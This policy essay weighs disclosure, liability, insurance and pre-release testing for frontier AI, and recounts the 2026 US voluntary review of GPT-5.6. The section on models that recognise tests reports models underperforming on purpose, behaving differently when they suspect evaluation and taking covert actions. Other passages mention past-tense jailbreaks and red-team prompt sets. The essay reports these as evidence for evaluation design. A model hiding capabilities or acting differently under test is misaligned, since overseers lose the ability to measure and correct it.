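There is little direct evidence that AI customers behave like car buyers. IAPP's *How AI liability risks are challenging the insurance landscape* reports "initial signs" that insurers consider a company's AI practices when deciding whether to offer cover, but industry members told IAPP that standard approaches would take time. Reviewing how a company uses AI also differs from reading a public body's tests of the model. For purchasing departments, the argument still rests mostly on the analogy with other products.

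Cloud companies that sell access to several developers' models know how much their customers use each model, so they could compare usage before and after AISI or CAISI publishes a report, much as Jin and Leslie compared restaurant revenue. Until someone does this, a government that relies on disclosure is guessing how customers will react.

### Harm to people who did not choose the model

The main limit of disclosure is that it helps people protect themselves when they choose a product but does much less for people harmed by someone else's choice. Better evidence on customers would not remove that limit. The institute's calculation includes only deaths of people inside the rated vehicle.

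Suppose a user gains $10,000 from a model that will do her $2,000 of harm, and her use of it does an expected $50,000 of harm to other people. A government tests the model and publishes all three figures. She understands them fully and keeps using the model, because she is still $8,000 better off. Counting everyone, her decision produces an expected loss of $42,000. She would have stopped if the test had shown $12,000 of harm to herself, but a finding of $500,000 of harm to others would not have changed her own net gain.

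She might stop out of conscience, but only if she counts a stranger's loss at more than 16% of her own, since the $8,000 she stands to gain is 16% of the stranger's $50,000 loss. Plenty of people would stop. But those who carry on are the people who care least about strangers, including anyone who wants to cause the harm. The developer also has little reason to step in, because a satisfied customer is unlikely to leave.

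Publication can still help potential victims by warning them, as AISI did with its report on Mythos Preview. If the other people in the example could cut their expected harm to $10,000 by spending $5,000 on defences, the warning would save them $35,000. But the user's decision would still leave them and the user $7,000 worse off in total. Victims also have no such defence against some harms. A company can update its software, but the public can't do much about a new pathogen before it appears.

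More accurate information can even make matters worse for other people. Crash ratings leave out a car's weight, because the frontal tests imitate a collision between two vehicles of equal size. A heavy car protects its occupants but endangers everybody else. In Duong and Scott's crash data, an extra 1,000 pounds in the opposing vehicle raised the risk of death by about 31% of the average risk. They estimate that if ratings took account of weight, buyers would respond to a 100-pound rise in the weight of the average car by choosing cars 7 pounds heavier, at an immediate cost of up to $215 million in road deaths. The sizes of these effects are doubtful, since in one input award-winning cars cut the risk of death by 0.18 percentage points, which is more than the average risk of 0.11%. The direction makes sense, though, because buyers who learn that weight protects them have a reason to choose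 heavier cars.

### Making someone pay for the harm

A government that doesn't want to block the model could make the user or the developer pay for the damage. If our user expected to pay the full $50,000, she would give up the model without an official telling her to. Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, compared this approach with safety rules in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983). He argued that liability leaves decisions to the people who often know most about their own risks, and avoids much of the administrative cost when no harm occurs. But the responsible party may be unable to pay, or may never be sued.

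In *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, Shavell (1983) considers a party that spends x on taking care and then has a probability p(x) of causing an accident that does harm h. The best level of spending for society minimises x + p(x) × h. But a party that has assets y, and would be sued with probability q after an accident, minimises x + p(x) × q × min(h, y), where min(h, y) is the smaller of the harm and the assets. Any harm beyond the value of its assets therefore doesn't affect how much the party spends on care.

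The user's expected harm of $50,000 might be a 1% chance of a $5 million disaster. If she owns $600,000, she can lose no more than that in court, so her expected loss is $6,000. That is less than her $8,000 gain, so she carries on. With more than $800,000 she would stop, even if she could pay for less than a fifth of the damage. Liability can therefore deter people who could not pay in full, as long as they have enough to lose. If victims would identify and sue her only half the time, though, she would need to own more than $1.6 million to be deterred.

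In an example from Shavell, parties could cause anywhere from $10,000 to $100,000 of harm, and a regulator who could not tell them apart had to require the same minimum spending on care from each. With regulation alone, the best minimum was $86.12.

| Assets | Chance of a lawsuit | Better if used alone | Best minimum if both apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| $80,000 | 90% | Liability | $70 |
| $70,000 | 65% | Liability | $76 |
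| $60,000 | 50% | Regulation | $86.12 |

In the first two rows, combining liability with regulation works better than using either alone, because fear of a lawsuit leads the more dangerous parties to do more than the rule requires. In the last row, liability is so weak that it adds nothing to the rule. Shavell's model supports setting some requirements in advance when a party could cause more damage than it can pay for. It doesn't by itself support letting officials refuse a particular AI model, since a general rule, such as one on protecting model weights from theft, would fit his description of regulation equally well.

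Serious misuse of AI looks more like the last row. A company whose network has been down for a week may never learn who attacked it or which model the attacker used, and the attacker may be abroad or have no money. Developers are easier to find and much richer. The economics site EconoFact cites reports that Anthropic is using some of its own funds towards a $1.5 billion settlement, so a large developer can survive a bill of that size. But no developer could pay for the damage from a pandemic, and a small laboratory that publishes its model's weights might be unable to pay for the damage from one bad cyberattack.

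### Insurance

Insurance might fill the gap, since an insurer can pay more than its customer and can charge reckless customers higher premiums. American car insurers have contributed about $600 million to the IIHS and its sister institute, whose research helps prevent crashes that insurers would otherwise have to pay for. AI insurers might come to value public tests for the same reason.

But a party that cannot pay for the damage also has little reason to insure against it. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) gives the example of someone with $30,000 who could face a liability of $100,000. If he buys full cover, 70% of his premium goes towards the $70,000 he would never have had to pay, so he may sensibly buy less cover or none. Insurance can also make people less careful if the insurer cannot see what precautions they take. An insurer can check that a factory has sprinklers more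 easily than it can check how thoroughly a developer has trained a model to refuse dangerous requests. A public test of safeguards could therefore help insurers even if no ordinary customer read it.

Many insurers are trying to avoid AI risks. The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI-related risks from corporate policies* reports that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley asked American regulators to let them exclude these risks from corporate policies. The law firm Fenwick says the market is moving from policies that don't mention AI to ones that specify whether they cover it, and that more of these exclude AI than include it. Specialist policies exist, but PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In* puts their limits between $2 million and $50 million. EconoFact, citing the Financial Times, says that OpenAI could not buy enough insurance for the lawsuits it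 might face.

Insurers have difficulty with simultaneous claims as well as large ones, because they normally rely on most of their customers not claiming at the same time. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon, quoted in AI Central's *The coverage gap*, thinks insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but can't price the risk of a fault in a widely used model that leads thousands of businesses to claim at once.

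A government could require developers to buy enough insurance to cover a catastrophe before they release a model. The requirement would apply even to developers who would otherwise choose not to buy insurance. But if no insurer would sell a developer that coverage, the developer could not lawfully release the model, and insurers would have blocked the release.

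## Turning a test result into a decision to block

Anyone who can refuse a release, whether an official or an insurer, needs a more conclusive test result than an adviser does. AISI reported that it could not tell whether Claude Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended network. A hospital could respond by tightening its defences, and a firm with little worth stealing could ignore the report. An official or insurer with the same evidence must either allow the release or refuse it, and the decision binds everyone, including people who would have weighed the risk differently.

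In 2025, several developers released new models with extra safeguards after they could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. A government making the same decision would have had to explain why that uncertainty justified imposing conditions rather than blocking the release. The report describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act early may adopt measures that don't work, while those that wait for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm.

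### False alarms and misses

A test can fail a safe model, which is a false alarm, or pass a dangerous one, which is a miss. Suppose 2% of the models that developers submit to an agency are dangerous, and the agency's test fails 90% of the dangerous models and 10% of the safe ones. Out of 1,000 models, 20 are dangerous, and 18 of those fail. Of the 980 safe models, 98 also fail. So only 18 of the 116 models that fail, or about 16%, are dangerous.

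Failing the test raises the chance that a model is dangerous from 2% to 16%. That makes the test informative, though many people would expect a figure closer to 90%. The figure is lower because safe models greatly outnumber dangerous ones, so even a modest rate of false alarms produces many of them. An adviser could publish the 16% estimate and stop there, but a gatekeeper has to decide whether it is high enough to block the model. That depends on how much people would lose if a safe model were blocked or a dangerous one released.

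A simple rule is to block a model if p × H > B, where p is the probability that the model is dangerous, H is the harm it would do if it were, and B is the benefit people would lose if the agency blocked it. For a failed model, p is 18/116, so H must be more than about 6.4 times B. Take Wren, Alder's model from the earlier example. If blocking it would cost its users $100 million, the agency should block it after a failed test only if a dangerous Wren would do more than about $644 million of harm. (The rule treats a small chance of a huge loss as no worse than a certain loss of the same average size. An agency that especially wants to avoid catastrophes would block sooner.)

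The same rule shows when the test is worth running. Without a test, the agency should block every model if the harm is more than 50 times the benefit, and otherwise block none. Two of the 884 models that pass the test are still dangerous, so the agency should block a model that passes only if the harm is more than 442 times the benefit. The result therefore affects the decision only when the harm is between 6.4 and 442 times the benefit. The worst risks may exceed that range. If a dangerous model could contribute to a pandemic that did 1,000 times as much harm as the model did good, passing this test would not justify releasing it.

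The next table changes only the false-alarm rate. The test still catches 90% of dangerous models, and 2% of all models are still dangerous.

| Safe models that wrongly fail | Chance that a failed model is dangerous | Harm needed to justify blocking it |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 8% | 11.9 times the benefit |
| 10% | 16% | 6.4 times |
| 5% | 27% | 3.7 times |
| 1% | 65% | 1.5 times |

If the test caught every dangerous model but still failed 10% of safe ones, the share of failing models that are dangerous would rise only from 16% to 17%. An agency that wants to justify its refusals should therefore work on reducing false alarms first, although catching more dangerous models would make a pass better evidence that a model is safe.

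Retesting the models that fail can reduce false alarms. If the second test had the same error rates and its mistakes were unrelated to those of the first, about 26 of the 116 models would fail twice, and 62% of those would be dangerous. However, nearly two more dangerous models would pass. A second test that reused the same questions would probably repeat many of the same mistakes, so it would remove fewer false alarms.

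Users lose much less from a seven-week delay for retesting than from a permanent ban, but the delay also prevents only seven weeks of harm. It therefore does not improve the balance between harm and benefit by itself. It helps if the agency learns something or the developer fixes something during that time.

All of these rates are invented, and an actual agency would struggle to replace them with measured ones. Nobody has a large collection of frontier models already known to be dangerous or safe on which to try a test. As a partial remedy, *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) recommends running the test on a reference model known to have the dangerous ability and recording how often the test detects that ability. Kaur writes that laboratories routinely build such models but almost none publish the detection rate. Measuring false alarms is harder still, because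 it requires a model that everyone agrees is safe.

### What a clean result can prove

Testers often send a model a long list of harmful requests and count the harmful answers. Finding none is strong evidence against frequent failures but weak evidence against rare ones. Kaur calculated how strong this evidence is for a list of 520 prompts, the length of AdvBench, a widely used public set.

| How often the model gives a harmful answer | Chance of a clean result on 520 prompts | Prompts needed to bring that chance below 5% | Prompts needed by a very cautious regulator |
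|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | 299 | 915 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59% | 2,995 | 9,204 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 95% | 29,956 | 92,097 |

The regulator in the last column considers an unsafe release 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay. Before testing, it thinks the model is equally likely to fail at the stated rate or at half that rate. The calculation uses the blocking rule's trade-off between harm and lost benefit to work out how much testing the regulator needs. The largest of the eight test suites that Kaur examined has 2,100 items. If a model failed none of them, this regulator would be satisfied about failures that happen once in 100 requests, but not about rarer ones. Even a model that failed only once in 10,000 dangerous requests would answer about 100 of them if it received a million.

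Even these figures are optimistic, because they are correct only if every prompt is an independent trial. Test writers often produce many versions of the same request, and a model that refuses one version will probably refuse the others. Kaur estimates that with 25 versions of each request and a modest correlation between the answers, a list is only as informative as a list of independent prompts 29% as long. AdvBench's 520 prompts would then be as informative as about 150 independent ones.

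Skilled attackers can provide better evidence than long lists of test prompts. Suppose a team of experts would break the safeguards of 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. Kaur calculates that one failed attempt by such a team is as reassuring as about 4,400 prompts that trigger no failure, when the failure being tested for happens once in 1,000 requests. But if the team would instead break 85% of safe models, its result is little evidence about any particular model. A jailbreak, such as the disputed one in the Fable 5 case, is therefore weak grounds for singling out one model if the same effort would have broken its rivals too.

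A clean result also cannot rule out dangers the testers never looked for. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that finding no risks does not mean the risks are low, especially when testers have limited access or resources. It cites research in which people got past safety training just by rephrasing a harmful request in the past tense.

### Models that recognise tests

A test is a good guide to real use only if the model behaves the same way in both, but many models can tell the two apart. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) tested whether twelve models could tell which of 746 records of AI conversations and coding sessions came from tests (413) and which came from real use (333). On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. The newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than that company's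 older ones.

The experiment measured whether models could recognise a test when asked to. It did not measure whether they do so unprompted or behave differently as a result, and the evidence on that is mixed. *SayDo* (2026) tested models on hazardous tasks, including some in which they controlled a simulated robot. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes in which its written reasoning mentioned a suspected test, and in 39% of the others. The model may have behaved more safely because it suspected a test, or the tasks that looked most like tests may also have been the most obviously hazardous ones, which it might have refused anyway. *SayDo* found no systematic influence of suspecting a test on outcomes, and in one episode the model wrote that it was probably in a test where it ought to refuse, then carried out the dangerous action.

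*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) summarises experiments that changed what models write about being tested to see whether this affects their behaviour. The change altered how often models took covert actions in one experiment, but had at most a small effect on their answers in another. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 models with public weights, concludes that safety claims based on benchmarks can mislead readers unless they specify which kind of evaluation awareness was measured.

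If a model recognizes that it is being tested, an agency could make either type of error. It could miss a danger because the model behaves better during the test than it otherwise would, or does worse than it could on a test of dangerous abilities. Researchers have seen models underperform in this way in experiments. The agency could also raise a false alarm because, as Li and colleagues point out, a model may behave badly if it detects that it is in a simulation where its actions have no consequences. The agency therefore can't correct for recognition just by making its pass mark stricter, since it would first have to know which way the results were wrong.

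### Abilities that testers fail to draw out

A model may also fail a task because the testers stopped it too early. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen et al., 2026), a study led by AISI researchers, gave models far more computing power per attempt than evaluations usually allow. On 71 capture-the-flag tasks, all ten models examined were still improving when they reached the limit of 50 million tokens, so AISI does not know the most they can do.

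The effect of a higher token limit depends on the subject. Raising the limit from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised scores by about 12 percentage points on a set of very hard mathematics problems, while a much larger increase added almost nothing on medical questions. Newer models also tended to gain more from high limits, so a test with a fixed limit can increasingly understate progress. Some of the gain came from letting models submit answers repeatedly, and on the cyber tasks the testers told them whether each answer was right. This feedback is realistic for many attacks, because the attacker can see whether an attempt worked, but it would be less realistic for someone planning a biological attack with no safe way to check the model's advice.

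An advisory body can publish the whole curve showing how a model's performance rises with spending, but an agency that can block release has to choose a point on that curve. If the agency blocks any model that solves at least half the tasks, the same model might pass with a budget of 5 million tokens and fail with 50 million. The agency would have to fix the budget, the tools the model may use and the number of attempts in advance. Otherwise, a developer could fairly complain that the agency had chosen the result. Attackers with more money could still exceed the agency's budget.

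Results also go out of date. *Frontier Lag* (2026), which examined how academic papers report AI abilities, treats a test score as a description of one model in one set-up at one time. Someone may later find a better way to use the same model without changing its weights. The model is then more dangerous than when it was tested, even though the testers made no mistake. An adviser can publish an update, but a gatekeeper who has already approved the model needs the power to reopen the decision.

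### The risk a model adds

So far, H has meant all the harm that a dangerous model would do. But blocking the model would not prevent any part of that harm that attackers could do with something already available. The blocking rule should therefore use marginal risk, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines as the extent to which a model increases risk beyond what existing models and other technologies already pose.

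Suppose a dangerous Wren would do $1 billion of harm. With a 16% chance that Wren is dangerous, the expected harm is about $155 million. That exceeds the $100 million in benefits lost by blocking it, so the agency should block it. Now suppose attackers could do $800 million of the damage with a rival model that anyone can download. A dangerous Wren would then add only $200 million of harm, the expected added harm would be $31 million, and the agency should allow the release. But the rival model may also reduce the benefit of releasing Wren. If Wren's customers could get $80 million of their $100 million in benefits from the rival, blocking Wren would cost them only $20 million, and the agency should block it. A developer who argues that its model adds little risk because rival models can do the same things may also be admitting that it adds little benefit.

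Measuring marginal risk is harder than defining it. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) supports the idea but finds that most evaluations do not compare models systematically with existing tools. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) sets out one way to make the comparison. Analysts first estimate the harm from attackers who use little or no AI. Experts then judge how a model with given test results would change each part of the estimate, such as the chance that an attack succeeds. A computer simulation combines their answers into a range of estimated harm. This method makes the assumptions visible, but the accuracy of the range depends on the experts' guesses about attacks that mostly haven't happened.

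*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) applies similar reasoning to cyberattacks with a model as capable as Mythos Preview, and asks which release conditions would keep the added harm below $1 billion. It counts extra attacks separately from any rise in their success rate. Counting attempts alone would exaggerate the harm, because AI may encourage less skilled people to attempt very difficult break-ins, and most of them will fail. Asking which conditions are safe enough is more useful than asking only whether to allow release, because restricting who can use a model may remove much of the harm while keeping much of the benefit.

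If an agency compares each new model only with the previous one, it could approve ten in a row that each add a small risk and end up with a large risk that it never decided to accept. It could avoid this by also comparing new models with those available on a fixed date, but it would then sometimes block a model whose dangers were already widespread.

### Errors in drug approval

Drug regulators have made yes-or-no decisions on uncertain evidence for decades, and economists have tried to count their mistakes. The best-known attempt concerns a 1962 change in American law. Before then, manufacturers had to show that a new drug was safe, and they could sell it unless the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) objected within a time limit of at most 180 days. Congress then required manufacturers to prove that the drug worked as well. It also removed the time limit, so a drug now stayed off the market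 if the FDA did nothing.

Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, found that companies introduced an average of 41.5 new chemical drugs a year from 1951 to 1962, but only 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970. His model, based on earlier data on prescriptions and spending on doctors, predicted about 41 a year under the old law. He valued the lost benefits at $300 million to $400 million a year. Even on assumptions that favoured the law, patients saved at most about $150 million a year by not buying drugs that didn't work, and he thought the true figure was less than half that. He judged that the law cost consumers as much as a 5% to 10% tax on their drug purchases.

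A fall in the number of new drugs would not prove that the FDA was making mistakes if it was mainly keeping out bad ones. Peltzman argued that it was not doing so, and that an arbitrary quota on new drugs would have had much the same results. His evidence for this is weaker than his evidence that the number of new drugs fell. When he checked new drugs against the American Medical Association's evaluations, he classed eight of 80 from 1960 to 1962 as ineffective or unproven, but only two of 94 from 1964 to 1970. Such small numbers could differ by chance, but they suggest that the law did keep out some bad drugs.

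McGuire, Nelson and Spavins (1975) published a comment on the study in the same journal, and the size of the loss remains disputed. One reason is that introductions of new drugs had already fallen from 63 in 1959 to 27 just before the law passed. Peltzman attributes that earlier fall to market conditions and the later one to the law, but he fitted his model to only 15 years of data. A comparison with Britain supports him. In 1960 and 1961 the United States introduced 13% more new drugs than Britain, and from 1966 to 1971 it introduced about half as many. His calculation leaves out the law's effects on safety. In separate work he concluded that these effects made the net loss larger, but a critic who values avoided injuries more highly could reach a different total.

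Later research suggests that much of the harm from requiring drug approval comes from slow review. The Prescription Drug User Fee Acts had companies pay fees so that the FDA could review drugs faster. *Assessing the Safety and Efficacy of the FDA* estimates that consumers gained between $5 billion and $19 billion from this change. *Peltzman Revisited* (Mulligan, 2021) finds that the accelerated approval of vaccines in 2020 had unprecedented net benefits. An agency can therefore reduce the harm from its false alarms and delays by hiring more reviewers, without lowering its standards.

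Standards may need to differ between products as well. In a typical drug trial, the FDA accepts a 2.5% chance of approving a drug that does nothing. *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?* (Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat, 2019) uses data on how much death and disability each disease causes to estimate what chance would minimise the total harm to patients from approving ineffective drugs and rejecting effective ones. For pancreatic cancer, which is usually fatal and had no existing therapy in the analysis, the best figure was between 23.9% and 27.8%. For prostate cancer, which is less deadly, it was between 1.2% and 1.5%. By this measure, the FDA is far too strict about pancreatic cancer drugs and slightly too lenient about prostate cancer drugs.

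The reasoning is the same as in the blocking rule. For a patient who is otherwise likely to die soon, missing a drug that works is much worse than trying one that doesn't. An earlier version of the study, Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015), gives figures between the two extremes, such as 16.6% for cirrhosis of the liver and 8.1% for heart disease caused by high blood pressure. It also finds that a trial should be larger if more patients will depend on its result.

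For AI, this suggests that an agency should set different pass marks for different dangers. It could tolerate more false alarms in tests for help with biological weapons than in tests for help with petty fraud. But it could not copy the lenient standard for pancreatic cancer drugs just because a model would be very useful to its customers. A dying patient who takes an unproven drug bears most of the risk, whereas the victims of a cyberattack carried out with a model may never have used it. Doctors also prescribe a cancer drug to people with cancer, while a single release makes a frontier model available for medical research, software and crime, so the agency has to weigh all the benefits against all the harms in one decision.

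### A product that changes after approval

"An FDA for AI?", by Daniel Carpenter and Carson Ezell, compares AI regulation with drug regulation. The comparison holds well for the basic problem, since in both cases officials must weigh the harm from a bad product against the loss from refusing a good one. But a pill contains the same chemical that went through the trial, whereas a developer can change an AI model after testing and give every customer the new version within hours.

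The FDA had approved over 800 AI-enabled medical devices by May 2024, according to *Certified Safe* (2024), which argues for seriously considering approval rules for frontier AI. Officials can test a program that looks for tumours in scans against its stated purpose, but a general-purpose model has no such defined use. A new tool or internet connection can also give it new abilities after approval.

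*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* recommends retesting the affected parts of a model after any material change to its training data, later training, design, tools or method of release. It can be hard to decide which changes are material. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a study in which models retrained to sound warmer became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice, while their scores on standard benchmarks stayed about the same. A developer might reasonably have considered the change in tone too minor to report, and quickly rerunning the benchmarks would not have revealed the problem.

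Retesting a model after every update would bring back the false alarms. If an agency wrongly fails 10% of safe models and a developer updates a safe model eight times a year, the model has a 57% chance of failing at least once that year, assuming each test's mistakes are independent. An agency also should not let a developer resubmit the same model until it passes, because under the same assumption, a dangerous model with a 10% chance of passing each test has a 27% chance of passing at least one of three.

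With a hosted model, the developer could keep offering the approved version while the agency tests the update. A false alarm would then mean that customers lose only the improvement, not the whole service, which makes B in the blocking rule much smaller and a temporary refusal easier to justify. This works less well if the update repairs a security flaw, because customers would be left with the faulty version during testing. An agency could let urgent repairs through first and test them afterwards.

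No such arrangement is possible for published weights, because anyone who downloads them can change the model without asking the agency. An agency that approves their publication in effect also approves the versions other people will make from them.

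## How voluntary review came to govern releases in the United States

No American law required OpenAI to get approval before releasing GPT-5.6 in June 2026, and no agency had published a test the model had to pass. OpenAI still limited the launch to a small group of companies for almost two weeks because two White House offices asked it to. Over the previous two months, the administration had drafted a voluntary review process, dropped it hours before the signing ceremony, and then adopted a version with a shorter review.

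### From Mythos to the executive order

After Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April, some senior officials, reportedly including Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, wanted an established process for examining such models before release. By May they had a draft order under which developers could give the government access to models up to 90 days before release. The White House invited the leaders of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to a signing on 21 May, then cancelled it about three hours beforehand, when some executives were already flying to Washington.

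David Sacks, the president's former AI adviser, had called him that morning, according to *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026). Sacks reportedly told him that people in the industry feared voluntary review would become a licensing requirement and let China take the lead. The draft already disclaimed any licensing requirement, so the critics must have doubted that the disclaimer would hold. Frazier and Rozenshtein thought that dropping the order made informal control more likely, since officials would keep negotiating access case by case without stable rules. Some of Trump's own supporters wanted him to go further, and days earlier Steve Bannon and more than 60 allies had urged him to make testing mandatory.

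Trump signed Executive Order 14409 in private on 2 June. Pompilio (2026) noted in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* that its text is nearly identical to the leaked draft. The lobbying firm BGR (2026) found two notable differences. The order cut the review period from 90 days to 30, although some in the industry had wanted 14, and added the commerce secretary to the list of officials to consult. Sean Cooksey, a managing director at BGR, concluded that Sacks had won a delay but "lost the war".

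### What the order asks for

The order gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring models' "advanced cyber capabilities". The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency, CISA, share the work, but the director of the NSA sets the threshold after consulting other officials. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) points out that this gives the final decision to an intelligence agency rather than a civilian body such as NIST.

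A model that reaches the threshold is a "covered frontier model". The order's definition doesn't depend on how much computing power or money went into training, and it leaves out biological risk. Developers can ask whether a model they are still building is covered. Officials share their assessments "as appropriate", so a company may learn whether its model is covered but not how officials decided.

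The developer of a covered model can then give the government access for up to 30 days, with protections for confidentiality and intellectual property. The order doesn't specify whether "access" means an ordinary account, a version that doesn't refuse requests, or the model's weights. In the text printed in the Federal Register, the 30 days come before release to "other trusted partners", whom the developer and the government choose together, although news reports often describe them as a wait before public release. The order sets no limit on how long those partners can have the model before the public does. If Alder gave officials access to Wren on 1 June, its partners might have to wait until 1 July, and everyone else could wait much longer.

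The order sets no penalty for a developer that declines to take part. The developer might miss out on closer security cooperation with the government, but it would also avoid the more probing questions about its model's design and training data that the Congressional Research Service expects. Nothing in the order compels a company to hand over an unreleased model. Breaking Defense (2026) argues that developers can't opt out of the NSA's benchmarking, which is true of models that the NSA can buy access to like anyone else.

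The greater risk comes from powers the government already had. The order's licensing disclaimer covers only the section on frontier models, and another section preserves every agency's existing legal authority. The Commerce Department could therefore restrict two Anthropic models under export-control law on 12 June without contradicting the order. The order also creates no enforceable rights, so a developer can't sue the government for breaking the disclaimer.

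### The release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to officials for about a month before the launch, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, met White House staff in early June. The company knew it might have to stagger the release but did not expect the government to approve each customer, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026).

The national cyber director's office made the request together with the White House's science policy office. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called it the first time the US government had asked an American company to restrict a model before launch. The Commerce Department, unlike either office, issues export licences, and it had imposed the controls on Anthropic on 12 June. Altman discussed GPT-5.6 with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick on 24 June. Lutnick wanted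 to be sure that all the relevant parts of government had tested and approved the model. The Information reported that Altman told employees the same day that a limited preview was the best way to get the model widely released soon.

The preview began on 26 June with about twenty companies. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI supplied the names and the government gave feedback. Altman told staff in a memo that the government was approving access one customer at a time, according to Quartz (2026). OpenAI's public announcement referred only to partners "whose participation has been shared with the government".

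A source told Axios that the government had stepped in because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* described the strongest version of the model as better at finding and fixing weaknesses than at reliably carrying out whole attacks. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, it found bugs and some of the building blocks of an attack but did not produce a complete, working attack by itself. This put it below the level of cyber ability that OpenAI's policy calls critical. But OpenAI acknowledged that its tests could not cover every way of using the model, and gave that uncertainty as one reason for a phased release.

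OpenAI might therefore have been somewhat cautious without the request. However, Altman began his launch-day post, which the Center for American Progress quotes, with "Bad news" and explained that the preview had replaced "the open access launch we were planning on". The request probably did change the launch, even if OpenAI also saw some merit in a slower one.

CAISI tested the model further while OpenAI's technical staff stayed in Washington to answer questions. Late on 7 July, OpenAI announced a general launch for 9 July. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) cites a source who said the administration had given the company a green light. A White House official disputed this, saying "No such permission is required or granted," and pointed to the June order. The order states only that its section on frontier models does not authorise a licensing requirement,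 though Axios described it as barring mandatory licensing.

On the day of the launch, Altman said OpenAI had made "many changes" during its talks with Lutnick, Bessent and other officials (Smillie, 2026, *Altman says OpenAI made 'many changes' during talks with U.S*). He didn't describe any of them. He thought government testing was good if the process was "understandable, fair and quick", and expected the next release to go more smoothly. Developers also make changes after advisory tests, so the changes alone don't show that the government controlled the release. The list of approved customers is better evidence, because officials had a say in who could use the model while OpenAI was making the changes.

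### The unpublished framework

OpenAI had accepted the preview partly because the framework promised by the June order did not yet exist. The administration finished the framework by the 1 August deadline and arranged to discuss it with companies on 4 August, but an official gave CBS News no details of its contents (*Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). The White House also would not disclose who had seen it or when companies would start using it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*).

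Stan (2026) reported in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the largest developers have read the framework, but officials left most open-source developers out of the preview. A large company can plan its launch around rules that a smaller rival has to guess. A coalition of groups from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework, and several senators wrote to the administration to ask how it worked.

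The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued federal agencies, as Hale (2026) reported in early September in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*. Within two weeks, the government had handed over 132 pages of records, but they revealed very little, according to Marcus (2026) in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*. In early November, the administration declined to produce key documents despite its September agreement with the group, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

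The US government has as good a reason as Britain's AISI to keep its test questions secret, but that reason doesn't apply to its procedure. Publishing how many days a review takes, or whether a company can contest a finding, wouldn't reveal how to break into a network. According to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), the questions still open in October included which models the framework covers, who can see it, and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The last question matters to AISI because it needs access to American models.

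### The September accord and the position in December

The administration added a second voluntary arrangement on 29 September, when Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord on the companies' internal safety controls. Trump called it "morally binding" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The accord acknowledges that turning its steps into law "may make sense" over time.

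On 3 December the companies accepted dates for carrying it out. By 31 December, each is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and will aim to have completed a board committee review of its compliance. The controls should ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Stan (2026) pointed out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

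None of these commitments requires a company to wait for the government before releasing a model, but they could become the basis for a law. The White House task force that oversees them adopted its charter on 15 October and has 120 days, until about 12 February 2027, to consider how the government should handle advanced AI. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reported that the task force had commissioned a study of AI risks from the president's science advisers, including biological risks, which the June order left out.

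In early December 2026, American developers still had no general legal duty to get approval before releasing a model. But a secret review framework was in place, and the government had restricted one company's models by order and another's by request.

### Whether this is licensing

Adam Conner, who wrote the Center for American Progress analysis, accepts that no single step created a licensing system. But he argues that the steps add up to one, because the government now sets the standard for a model, influences who gets it early and affects when everyone else does. Conner also accepts that a president may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model, but he objects that this president can do so in secret. For instance, officials could approve the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner before an election and leave out the Democratic one without anyone outside knowing.

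People who have worked on AI policy from different positions describe the government's approach as a form of licensing. Jonathan Iwry, of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab, told Fortune that the government was building "a backdoor licensing regime" out of older legal powers. Dean Ball, a former adviser to the Trump administration, says an "informal" licensing regime began with the arrival of Mythos.

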